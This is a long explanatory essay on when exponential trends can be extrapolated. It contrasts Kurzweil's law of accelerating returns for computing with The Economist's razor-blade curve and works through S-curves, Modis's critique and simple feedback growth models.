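# When exponential trends can be extended: information technologies, razor blades and the tests that separate them

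## Exponential growth and the claim about information technology

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every unit of time. Money at compound interest grows this way, and so, for a while, do the number of rabbits in a new country and the number of transistors on a chip. Some exponential trends have lasted a century, while others stopped soon after people noticed them. Forecasters often can't tell from a chart of the early years which kind of trend they are looking at.

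The best-known rule for deciding which exponential trends can be extended is the law of accelerating returns, proposed by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He argues that information technologies keep improving exponentially because engineers use each generation of the technology to build the next. The standard example of a trend that should not be extended is the number of blades on a razor. Manufacturers raised it from one to five at shrinking intervals, so a curve through the launch dates soon reaches absurd numbers. Razors also lack the feedback Kurzweil describes, because a five-bladed razor does not help anyone design a six-bladed one.

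### Curves and log plots

If a quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time, T, stays the same however large the quantity gets. If it grows at a yearly rate r, then T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. A quantity that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years, while growth of 41 per cent doubles it in about two years and growth of 100 per cent in one.

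On an ordinary chart such a curve hugs the floor for most of its length and then shoots off the top, which makes it hard to judge by eye. A log plot cures this. The time axis is ordinary, but equal steps up the vertical axis stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of equal amounts, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. The steeper the line, the faster the growth. Here are three invented quantities that all start at 1:

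| Year | Gains 31 every decade | Doubles every two years | Height of the doubling quantity on a log plot (powers of ten) | S-curve with a ceiling of one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 1.5 | 32 |
| 20 | 63 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 94 | 32,768 | 4.5 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 125 | 1,048,576 | 6.0 | 511,856 |
| 50 | 156 | 33,554,432 | 7.5 | 971,060 |

The doubling quantity rises by 1.5 every decade on the log plot, so it forms a straight line. The last column is an S-curve, or logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. After 30 years it is only 3 per cent below the true exponential, and real data are rarely clean enough to show so small a gap. After 40 years it is about half the exponential's value, and after 50 years the exponential is about 35 times larger.

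Two other curves come up in arguments about technology. In a power law, a quantity is proportional to a fixed power of time, such as its square or cube, and its graph is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil claims that computing follows a double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. That curve bends upwards on a log plot but never reaches infinity. His word "singularity" makes it easy to mistake this claim for one about hyperbolic growth. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates the word with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, but adds that the growth rates of technology will stay finite.

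### Moore's law

Moore's law is the most famous exponential trend in technology. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) reports that Gordon Moore of Intel, one of the inventors of the integrated circuit, noted in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. That doubling is Moore's law in the narrow sense. Forecasters also use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time, even if the product contains no chip.

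The law in its narrow sense has to end, because nobody can make a transistor smaller than a few atoms. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, but this did not much concern him because he thought the number of transistors was the wrong thing to track. He preferred computing speed per dollar, which also reflects improvements in the design of the whole machine, such as starting one instruction before the last has finished. He plotted this measure for 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century and found that the growth was much older than the chip. It began with the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 United States census and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. The integrated circuit was the fifth method in the series (Kurzweil's word is "paradigm").

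The points on the log plot curved upward rather than forming a straight line. Kurzweil estimated that the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. He described the growth as double exponential because the doubling time was itself shrinking.

### From all of evolution to information technology

Kurzweil has stated the law of accelerating returns many times in forty years, and its scope has moved.

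Kurzweil's 2001 essay presents the law of accelerating returns as a law about evolution, including biological evolution. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the methods produced by one stage to create the next, so each stage comes faster. For example, DNA sped up the experiments of early life, and computer-aided design sped up the design of computers. As computing becomes more cost-effective, firms and governments also put more resources into improving it, and Kurzweil credits this second feedback loop with the rise in the growth rate itself. He includes a small mathematical model in which knowledge of how to build computers accumulates in proportion to the computing power already available.

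Kurzweil grants that each method follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, and that Moore's law is an S-curve too. He argues that exponential growth continues because a new method takes over as the old one flattens. *Kurzweil's Law*, a statement for the website Edge, describes one such handover. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and maintain the vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios. In Kurzweil's account, the approaching limit of one method creates pressure to develop its successor and brings in the research money to do so.

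Rabbits in Australia multiplied exponentially until food and space ran short, and an obvious objection to Kurzweil is that computing will hit similar limits. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are close to unbounded: the order it has already built up, which supplies better tools at each stage, and the disorder of its surroundings, which supplies new options to try. A heading in one of his books, reproduced on the page *Law of Accelerating Returns*, reads "Most Exponential Trends Hit a Wall ... but Not This One". He does accept a physical limit on how much computation matter and energy can support, but he put it beyond the present century.

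In this early form the law covers "all of technology", and information technologies are only where it can be measured precisely. For other technologies, Kurzweil relies on a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that plots the gap to the next milestone against the time before the present. He points out in the 2005 chapter that fifteen different lists of key events fall along much the same straight line. But both axes are logarithmic, so the straight line is a power law, not an exponential. The gaps also shrink roughly in proportion to the time remaining before the present, so they reach zero at whatever date the chart is drawn. The chart is therefore weak support for any claim about the next fifty years.

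By 2005 Kurzweil's argument centred on information technology. He wrote in his book that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace", a line quoted in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, an article by Rieber and a co-author for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil now gave two separate rates, with the pace of technical innovation in general doubling every decade and the power of information technologies doubling about every year. In the same chapter he still made his older, wider claim that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process, and he gave the size of the economy as an example.

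Kurzweil put the claim most sharply in a 2017 conversation, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He said that every information technology follows a predictable exponential path in its price, performance and capacity, but that technologies in general do not.

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, includes the mechanism in the definition, saying that the cost of information technologies falls exponentially because engineers can use each improvement to help design the one after it. Kurzweil puts it more simply in a summary of the book, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*: "we use one chip to design a better chip."

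In 2024 Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book appeared. That is roughly 13.5 doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which matches the doubling time he now gives. This is a remarkable record for a trend that many people expected to stop. But in 2005 he put the doubling time at about one year and said it was getting shorter, and even a steady doubling every year would have multiplied the figure by some 260,000. The 75-quadrillion-fold rise since 1939 in Kurzweil's summary implies an average doubling time of about eighteen months. By his own numbers, then, exponential growth continued, but the second exponential, the continued shortening of the doubling time, did not.

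### Three claims inside the law

Apart from the cosmic history, the recent versions of the law make three claims: information technologies improve exponentially, other technologies do not, and this is because people use each generation to make the next. Evidence against one claim is not necessarily evidence against the others. For example, computing could get exponentially cheaper for reasons unrelated to this feedback, and steel or solar panels could improve exponentially even if the feedback is real.

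Kurzweil claims in his book that "every aspect" of information technology improves exponentially. Rieber and the co-author think he does not mean this literally, since he has discussed exceptions such as the clock speed of processors. He tends to cite price-performance instead, the amount of computing that a dollar buys. That is a sensible measure, since most buyers care about little else, but it supports a narrower claim than the one in the book.

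The contrast with other technologies is harder to define because it depends on what counts as an information technology. Some cases look clear. In a passage of *The Second Machine Age* that Rieber quotes, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee say batteries have progressed slowly because they are chemical devices, not digital ones. Kurzweil defines the category far more loosely. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he applied the law to anything with measurable information content. In *Expect exponential progress* (Christian Science Monitor, 2008), he wrote that nanotechnology is an information technology and included solar panels as well. By 2017 he expected clothing and buildings to join the category through 3-D printing, and food through vertical farming and meat grown from cloned muscle tissue. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, the category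 ends up including everything of importance.

If a technology counts as an information technology whenever it starts to improve quickly, no evidence could count against the claimed contrast with other technologies. A fair test needs a definition fixed before anyone looks at the growth rates, and the natural one is based on function. An information technology stores, transmits or transforms information, rather than matter or energy. By that definition, a memory chip is an information technology and a solar panel is not, however fast its price falls.

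Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and now they use computers that settle many details of the next design. It is less clear whether this feedback explains the exponential growth. Kurzweil's second feedback loop, money, could explain much of the growth alone. The computer industry went from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars of yearly revenue by 2005, and research budgets grew with it. The 2001 essay also mentions a rival explanation from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. On that view, the doubling stayed on schedule because everyone in the industry planned for it.

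"Information" and "feedback" may not refer to the same technologies. A 2025 Cato Institute review of the 2024 book presents the law as applying to certain technologies that create feedback loops. Lathes create such a loop, because machinists use them to cut the parts of better lathes, but they are not an information technology. If feedback is what drives exponential improvement, lathes should have improved as chips did.

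### The dates that depend on it

Kurzweil has used the law to date two events. He expects a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, a date he has held to since 1999. In the test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. He expects the singularity in 2045, when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human minds to follow. In 2005 he estimated that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

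The hardware half of the 2029 forecast extends an exponential trend in how much computing a dollar buys. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a human brain. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2023. For the software he extended another exponential, the resolution of brain scanning, and expected engineers to copy the brain's methods from the scans by the mid-2020s. The software came from large language models instead of brain scans, but the date has held up well. Kurzweil recalls that 80 per cent of the experts at a Stanford conference on his 1999 prediction thought human-level AI was at least a century away. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date of 2029.

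Forecasts of this kind are much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the target. At one doubling a year, an estimate of the brain that is too low by a factor of 100 makes the predicted date less than seven years too early. But a billionfold improvement takes thirty doublings, which means thirty years at the pace Kurzweil gave in 2005, forty at the pace he gives now, and sixty at the two-year pace of Moore's law. If the curve is really an S-curve with a ceiling below the target, the predicted event never happens.

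Misclassifying a technology does similar harm. Kurzweil counts biology among the information technologies, so he extends the same law to medicine. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), this forecast does not seem to have come true.

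## The razor blade series and the limits of curve fitting

The comparison between razors and computer chips goes back to *The cutting edge*, a short, dry article that The Economist published on 16 March 2006 under the subheading "A Moore's law for razor blades?" A month earlier, Gillette had begun selling the Fusion, a five-blade razor, in North America. The magazine plotted the number of blades on a razor against the year each design came out and asked where the curve was heading.

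The Economist extrapolated the number of blades in two ways. If the points follow a power law, the 14-bladed razor arrives in 2100. If they follow a hyperbola, as the recent burst of launches suggested, the number of blades goes to infinity within a few years. The Economist added that five points were too few to settle which curve was right. Later articles used three different curves for the same five razors. Gizmodo's *Moore's Law for Razor Blades* repeated the power-law forecast of 14 blades and left out the hyperbola. A blog post called *Where is the Power?* (2006) treated the hyperbola as demonstrated, and another, *How Many Blades Can Gillette and Schick Fit on a Razor?* (2008), called the growth exponential.

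The Economist's article mentions neither Kurzweil nor the singularity. Rayner (2011) made that connection as a joke in *Waiting for the razor-blade singularity*, proposing to check with Kurzweil whether the singularity might come early on the evidence of razors. The joke contains a serious argument. If a curve through past data is reason enough to expect ever faster computers, it should also justify expecting razors with a hundred blades. Accepting only the forecast about computers therefore requires some reason other than the curve.

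Kurzweil gave a reason of that sort two months after the article, in a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly about a different chart (Kurzweil, 2006, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*). Kelly had cited an extension of Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary milestones past the present day. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because both of the chart's axes are logarithmic. He said that a forecaster may extend a straight line only on a log plot with an ordinary time axis. Even then, the forecaster must make sure that further methods exist to continue the growth and that they will not saturate. The reply does not mention razors, but both conditions apply to them.

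### Fitting the five razors

The dates need some care. King Camp Gillette had the idea of a razor with a disposable blade in 1895, began selling it in 1903 and received the patent in 1904. The Independent's *The knives are out in the razor wars* (2006) gives 1971 for Gillette's twin-bladed Trac II, 1998 for its Mach3, 2003 for the four-bladed Quattro from its rival Schick, and February 2006 for the Fusion. (The 2008 blog post has the last two a year late.)

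| Razor | Year | Blades | Yearly growth since the razor before | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillette safety razor | 1903 | 1 | | |
| Trac II | 1971 | 2 | 1.0% | 68 years |
| Mach3 | 1998 | 3 | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Quattro | 2003 | 4 | 5.9% | 12 years |
| Fusion | 2006 | 5 | 7.7% | 9 years |

The percentage increase gets larger at each step instead of staying the same, so the points bend upwards on a log plot and the razor series fails Kurzweil's first condition.

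A hyperbola does much better. The simplest kind has the form N = k/(T − t), where N is the number of blades, t is the year and T is the year in which the curve reaches infinity. Turning it upside down gives 1/N = (T − t)/k, which falls in a straight line and hits zero at T. So the test is whether 1/N falls steadily. For the last three razors it goes from 1/3 to 1/4 in five years and from 1/4 to 1/5 in three. The first drop is 1/12 and the second is 1/20, and both work out at exactly 1/60 a year. The curve is therefore

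N = 60 / (2018 − t)

and it passes through the last three points with no error at all. It gives 7.5 blades in 2010, 60 in 2017 and infinitely many in 2018.

This fit is less impressive than it looks, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can always pass through two points, and hitting the third exactly is luck. The formula also misses the older razors, giving half a blade in 1903 and 1.3 in 1971. Adding a constant fixes this. The curve N = 1 + 36/(2015 − t) gives 1.3, 1.8, 3.1, 4.0 and 5.0 blades in the five launch years, which all round to the correct whole numbers. It reaches infinity in 2015, which happens to be the date in Rayner's post.

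The next table compares both hyperbolas with two slower curves. The exponential is an ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithms of the five counts. The power law starts at zero in 1903 and passes through five blades in 2006 and The Economist's 14 in 2100.

| Year | Blades | Exponential, 1.4% a year | Power law from 1903 | 60/(2018 − t) | 1 + 36/(2015 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
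| 1998 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2003 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2006 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2010 | 5 (Gillette) | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| 2012 | 6 (Dorco) | 4.3 | 5.5 | 10 | 13 |
| 2015 | 7 (Dorco) | 4.5 | 5.7 | 20 | infinite |
| 2100 | | 15 | 14 | | |

In 2006 a hyperbola fit the data best, but the hyperbolas made by far the worst forecasts. The exponential was already a full blade too low in 2006, and the power law gave more than four blades for the three-bladed Mach3. Yet both were within three blades of the actual number in 2015, mainly because they predicted very little change.

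The date of infinity is also very sensitive to how the blades are counted. The Economist pointed out that the Fusion strictly has six blades, including one on the back for trimming. With six blades in 2006, a simple hyperbola through the Quattro and the Fusion becomes N = 36/(2012 − t), which reaches infinity in 2012, six years sooner. It still gives 2.6 blades for 1998, which rounds to the Mach3's three. The Independent mentions that the American Safety Razor company made a twin-bladed razor in 1942. If the second blade is dated to 1942, the gaps between launches are 39, 56, 5 and 3 years, and the steady acceleration across the century is reduced to a burst between 1998 and 2006.

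Every rising hyperbola of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date, whatever the data, so fitting one can estimate the date but can't test whether the quantity will grow that way. Heinz von Foerster fitted such a curve to world population in 1960. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fits a handful of measures of AI with the same formula as the second razor curve, a constant plus k/(T − t). The post is playful but open about choosing a hyperbola because a singularity needs a function that reaches infinity at a finite date, which an exponential never does.

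### What happened to the razors

Gillette stopped adding blades, and in April 2014 it launched a razor whose new feature was a swivelling hinge in the handle. It was the first new razor in the company's recent history to come without a new cartridge, according to *Why Gillette’s New Razor Is Good for Procter & Gamble* (Chernev, 2014). The hyperbola through the last three razors predicted 15 blades for that year.

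The South Korean manufacturer Dorco kept adding blades. It was selling a six-bladed razor directly to American customers by February 2012, when its distributor, Pace Shave (2012), advertised the razor as the world's first. Dorco USA's *Dorco® USA Releases Pace 7 for Men* (2015) announced the release of a seven-bladed model in October 2015. The trend therefore ended in 2006 if the chart includes only the market leader's razors, but merely slowed if it includes the whole industry's. Seven blades in 2015 is above the power law curve that reaches 14 in 2100, though neither series comes close to the hyperbola.

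An industry insider more or less gave a better forecast than any of the curves. In March 2006 The Independent asked Eric Kraus, a vice-president at Gillette, whether razors would stop at five blades. Kraus replied that the next razor was well advanced and did not necessarily have more blades. The same article quotes the owner of a men's grooming shop in Dallas, who guessed that razors would have ten blades by the end of the decade.

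There were good reasons to expect the blade count to stall. A Gillette spokeswoman told The Economist that each blade adds weight and size. Engineers therefore have to make the blades thinner and set them closer together, and the cartridge still has to be small enough to shave under the nose. Some of the growth came from rivalry. Schick took the title of "most blades" from Gillette with the Quattro, and Gillette took it back with the Fusion. Kraus denied that the Fusion was a response and said work on it had begun long before the Quattro came out. Even so, two companies competing to have the most blades can produce a run of quick launches without any underlying law, and the hyperbola was based only on such a run.

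The number of blades is also a poor measure of how well a razor shaves. Roger Hamby, of a cutlery research association in Sheffield, had watched hundreds of people shave in trials. He told The Independent that razors reached their best closeness more than thirty years earlier, with the first twin blades, and that extra blades might at most make shaving quicker for some people. In Gillette's own tests, men preferred the five-blade Fusion to the three-blade Mach3 by two to one. That preference suggests some improvement, but it doesn't show that the shave was five-thirds as good, which nobody would know how to measure. Patent-based estimates put hair removal among the slowest-improving technologies.

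Calculations per dollar, the usual measure for computing, is much closer to what buyers want than the number of blades on a razor. Kurzweil's figures for computing since 1939 also cover about 56 doublings, while going from one blade to five is only 2.3 doublings in a century. An exponential, a power law and a straight line can all run fairly close together over 2.3 doublings, but they differ by enormous factors over 56, so a forecaster can rule most of them out.

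The razors are less helpful as a test of Kurzweil's explanation. He would say that blades stalled because razors do not help anyone design razors. But Chernev explains the stall by diminishing returns: existing cartridges already shaved well enough, and improvements that customers would notice had become very hard to make. Kurzweil has used this kind of explanation himself. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, written around 2001, he accepted that transport was at the top of its S-curve. He attributed this mainly to a lack of pressure for anything better, since phone calls and virtual meetings were meeting much of the need for travel. If satisfied demand can stall progress in transport, it can also stall progress in razors, so the razor example can't settle whether feedback matters. The razor series does give good evidence for a smaller point, that a curve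 can fit past data very closely and still be worthless for prediction.

### Why early data hide a ceiling

The razor blade series was easy to judge, because no one needed a theory of growth to doubt that a razor would ever have infinitely many blades. A series that does follow a straight line on a log plot is much harder to judge, because it may still be the lower part of an S-curve.

The standard S-curve, the logistic, starts from a simple assumption. A quantity N grows at a rate r when it is small, and the growth rate shrinks in proportion as N approaches a ceiling K:

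growth rate = r · (1 − N/K)

The solution is N(t) = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt)), where A depends on the starting point. Long before the ceiling matters, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the curve is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = (K/A)·e^(rt). Dividing one by the other gives the exact relation between them:

N/E = 1 − N/K

The percentage by which an S-curve falls below its early exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The curve is 1 per cent below the exponential at 1 per cent of the ceiling, 10 per cent below at 10 per cent, and 50 per cent below at the halfway point.

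Suppose a technology doubles every two years at first and has now reached a tenth of its ceiling. Its growth rate has also fallen by a tenth, so the doubling time has gone from 2.0 years to 2.2. Measurements of technology commonly vary by far more than that from one product to the next. One doubling time earlier, the growth rate was only about 5 per cent below its initial value, and one before that it was under 3 per cent below, so nearly all the evidence for a ceiling is in the last two or three points. Fitting an exponential to the data makes the slowdown even harder to see, because the best-fitting line is slightly less steep than the initial trend and so passes closer to those last points.

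Yet a trend that looks healthy after decades of steady growth can be about six years from growing at half its original rate. On a logistic curve, the ratio N/(K − N), the part of the ceiling already reached divided by the part that remains, grows exponentially at the original rate. The ratio is 1/9 at a tenth of the ceiling and 1 at the halfway point. With a doubling time of two years, this ninefold rise takes 3.2 doublings, or a little over six years. After another six years the technology is at 90 per cent of its ceiling and has nearly stopped improving.

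Fitting a logistic curve instead to early data can rule out a low ceiling, but it can't distinguish a high ceiling from none at all. The first formula gives K = N / (1 − g/r), where g is the current growth rate. If growth has slowed by 10 per cent, the ceiling is ten times the present level. But if the true slowdown could be anything from 5 to 15 per cent, the ceiling could be anything from about 7 to 20 times the present level. If the slowdown could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent, the ceiling is at least five times the present level and may not exist.

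A longer history of growth helps less than one might expect, because the ratio N/E = 1 − N/K depends only on how close N is to the ceiling K, not on how long the growth has lasted. The 56 doublings in Kurzweil's computing record show that any supposed ceiling below today's level either didn't exist or was one engineers got around, but they don't measure the distance to the next one.

### Modis's charge against Kurzweil

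Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who has made a career of fitting logistic curves, argues in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He says that all natural growth is logistic, and that an exponential is just the early part of a logistic curve. Kurzweil mocks people who extend straight lines on ordinary graph paper, but Modis thinks he makes the same mistake on logarithmic paper.

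Several of the detailed criticisms are good. Kurzweil prints a statistic called R² beside his exponential fits, where a value of 1 means that the data and the curve rise and fall together perfectly. Modis points out that a high R² does not show that the curve is right, and the razor blade series supports his point. The exponential in the table above has an R² of 0.92, although the growth rate rose more than sevenfold over the series.

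Modis also collected the evolutionary milestones that Kurzweil used, and according to him, the first 14 of Kurzweil's 15 lists came from Modis's own articles. One of these consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another had arrived without dates, which he filled in. The fifteenth was an average of 13 of the others. The agreement between the lists therefore shows much less than it seemed to.

Later data also support Modis's criticism of the double exponential. Kurzweil divides performance by price and finds growth that speeds up even on a log plot. Modis replies that performance and price each follow a logistic, and that the ratio of two logistics need not be a double exponential and can even grow more slowly than a plain exponential. Kurzweil's own later figures show that the doubling time for computing per dollar stopped shortening after 2005.

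Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential, the point where growth becomes explosive. Modis objects that no such point exists, because an exponential grows at the same percentage rate throughout, and changing the chart's vertical scale moves the apparent knee. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agrees that the curve looks the same everywhere but says the consequences differ. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 machines to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world.

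But having shown that the knee is in the eye of the observer, Modis uses it to estimate ceilings. He picks the level at which people noticed an explosion in three cases and compares it with the final ceiling:

| Growth process | Where Modis puts the knee | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 2.5 billion in 1950, with a ceiling of 9 billion | 28% |
| World population, alternative date | about 700 million in the mid-17th century | 8% |
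| US oil, cumulative production | early 20th century | 10% |
| Transistors per chip | 2006, with at most five more doublings to come | about 3% |

From this, Modis concludes that growth after the knee cannot exceed a factor of 100. Kurzweil's chart shows supercomputers reaching 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045, so Modis puts the final ceiling below 10²⁵, whereas Kurzweil expects 10⁵⁰ or more.

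Three cases are very few for a law about all growth, and their ceilings were all forecasts when Modis wrote. The oil forecast has since failed. His curve had American production continuing to fall, but it more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, after drillers combined hydraulic fracturing with horizontal wells. The result also depends entirely on where one puts the knee. Modis puts it in 2045 for computing power, but for evolutionary milestones he accepts Kurzweil's claim that the knee is now. If he had also accepted that for computing per dollar, the rule would have allowed less than a hundredfold improvement after 2005. Kurzweil counts an 11,200-fold improvement by 2024.

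Not all growth is logistic. A growing quantity can also overshoot and collapse, flatten along a differently shaped curve, or simply stop, as the number of blades on Gillette's razors did. In logistic growth, the growth rate declines throughout, so an attentive forecaster gets at least some warning. The growth rate for blades was at its highest just before it fell to zero, so someone watching for the early signs of an S-curve would have seen none.

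### Adding up S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends have limits, so it isn't quite fair to say that he mistakes S-curves for exponentials. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who is much less optimistic about the future, grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows every apparent exponential is really some other curve. Modis concedes that Kurzweil accepts eventual limits in his book, but complains that he puts them too far off to matter. Kurzweil and Modis disagree about what happens when a particular method reaches its limit.

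Kurzweil answers that a new method takes over from the old one. In his reply to Lanier, he says that adding more machines to his charts reveals a "cascade" of S-curves, which together form a continuing exponential. He expected flat integrated circuits to reach their limits ten to fifteen years later and to be succeeded by three-dimensional circuits, which already existed in several small working versions.

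A chain of S-curves can certainly add up to an exponential. Suppose that each new method has a ceiling m times higher than the one before and arrives D years after it. The total then multiplies by m every D years, with some ripples where one method hands over to the next, and

doubling time = D · ln 2 / ln m

If each method raises the ceiling a hundredfold and a new one comes every 20 years, the total doubles every three years, even though each method's growth levels off. New methods must grow faster than the overall trend while they are young, or they would never catch up. American oil is a modest example of one such handover, which is why a logistic curve that fit the old method well gave a bad forecast.

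But the sum of the S-curves is exponential only if their ceilings rise by a steady factor at steady intervals. If new methods still arrive every 20 years but each raises the ceiling tenfold instead of a hundredfold, the doubling time rises from three years to six. If each method still raises the ceiling a hundredfold but they arrive every 30 years, it rises to four and a half years. If every method adds the same fixed amount, the total grows linearly. The sum of S-curves can take almost any shape, depending on their sizes and dates, so the existence of several S-curves does not explain why the total should be exponential.

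The record of handovers from one method to the next is also short. Kurzweil's five methods of computing give only four handovers, while the razor chart has five points. The handovers are still better evidence than the razors, because calculations per dollar remained a useful measure through each complete change of machinery. A count of blades cannot remain useful through such a change. Gizmodo's writer expected tiny robots to be removing hair in the shower by 2100, which would be a new method in Kurzweil's sense and would reduce the number of blades to zero.

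Four successes are weak evidence of how soon a fifth will come or how high its ceiling will be. The forecast therefore depends mainly on Kurzweil's second condition, that further methods exist and will not saturate. A forecaster has to check this by looking at laboratories and prototypes, because the past curve contains no information about it. Kurzweil supports a steady rhythm by pointing to feedback, in which engineers use today's computers to find and design the next method. Whether this feedback keeps m and D roughly constant depends on how fast the tools improve compared with how fast the design problems get harder.

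## Why feedback may or may not produce exponential growth

One equation is enough to describe the race between better tools and harder problems. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, and suppose that it rises at the speed

dA/dt = cA^φ

Here c is a constant that sets the pace, and φ (phi) measures how much the technology's present level helps or hinders further progress. If φ is zero, A gains the same amount every year. As the technology improves, the yearly gains grow if φ is positive and shrink if it is negative.

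Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(φ−1). This stays constant only when φ = 1, because only then does A drop out. For a technology that starts at A = 1, the solution is A = [1 + (1 − φ)ct]^(1/(1−φ)), or simply e^(ct) when φ = 1. With c = 0.1 it gives:

| φ | Formula | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 2.25 | 4 | 12.25 |
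| 0.9 | (1 + 0.01t)¹⁰ | 2.59 | 6.19 | 58 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − 0.01t)¹⁰ | 2.87 | 9.31 | 1,024 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − 0.05t)² | 4 | infinite | |

At φ = 0.5 the technology helps engineers improve it, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling. At φ = 1.5 growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity in year 20. So feedback produces exponential growth only when it has exactly the right strength.

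For feedback alone to keep growth exponential over a long period, φ must be very close to 1. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 are hard to tell from a true exponential after ten years, but Kurzweil's computing record since 1939 covers about 56 doublings, over which the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(56(φ−1)). If the doubling time started at the three years he gives for the early machines and nothing else changed, it would now be about 145 years with φ = 0.9 and about three weeks with φ = 1.1. His figures put it at about sixteen months, which corresponds to φ = 1.02. Either something holds φ very close to 1, or something besides feedback was also changing, as research budgets certainly were.

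### Kurzweil's own equations

The mathematical model in Kurzweil's 2001 essay has φ = 1 built in. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together, these assumptions mean that V grows at a rate proportional to itself.

Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that computing power (V) rises in proportion to knowledge (W), since independent innovations multiply each other's effects instead of adding up. He may be right, but the exponential result depends entirely on this assumption. With the same feedback loop, computing power would reach infinity at a finite date if V rose with the square of W (φ = 1.5), and would grow in a straight line if V rose only with the square root of W (φ = 0).

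To get his double exponential, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, which he takes to grow exponentially. The growth rate of V is now proportional to N, so doubling the spending doubles the growth rate. (The formula he prints at the end is an exponential of t², which accelerates more slowly, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

We can check this against his own data. The curve he fits to twentieth-century machines has a growth rate that rises 3.4-fold over the century. His model then implies that spending on computation also rose 3.4-fold, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Actual spending must have grown thousands of times over, because it began with some census tabulators and office calculators and ended with a worldwide industry. The model has no term for either possible explanation: that most of the extra money bought very little extra speed, or that progress was getting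 harder and the money was spent on keeping up the pace.

### Growth from growing effort

A second equation supplies the missing terms. Let S be research effort, measured in researchers or in spending after inflation. Then

growth rate of A = a · S^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if twice the effort gives twice the progress, and less than 1 if the added researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast progress gets harder as the technology improves, after allowing for any help from better tools. If effort stays constant, the equation reduces to the earlier one, with φ = 1 − β.

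Steady exponential growth is possible here even when β is well above zero. The growth rate of A stays constant if the rise in S^λ exactly cancels the fall in A^(−β), which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

With λ = 1 and effort growing by 6 per cent a year, the technology improves by 12 per cent a year if β is 0.5, and by 2 per cent if β is 3. If A grows faster than the rate for its β, the A^(−β) term slows it down, and if A grows more slowly, the same term lets it speed up. Growing effort is therefore a much less delicate source of exponential growth than feedback, which needs φ to equal 1.

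When λ = β = 1, multiplying both sides by A removes A from the right-hand side, leaving dA/dt = aS. The present technology then does not help produce the next one. Yet if effort grows by 7 per cent a year, the technology also settles into growing by 7 per cent a year, and a chart of its progress looks just like a chart of self-improvement with φ = 1.

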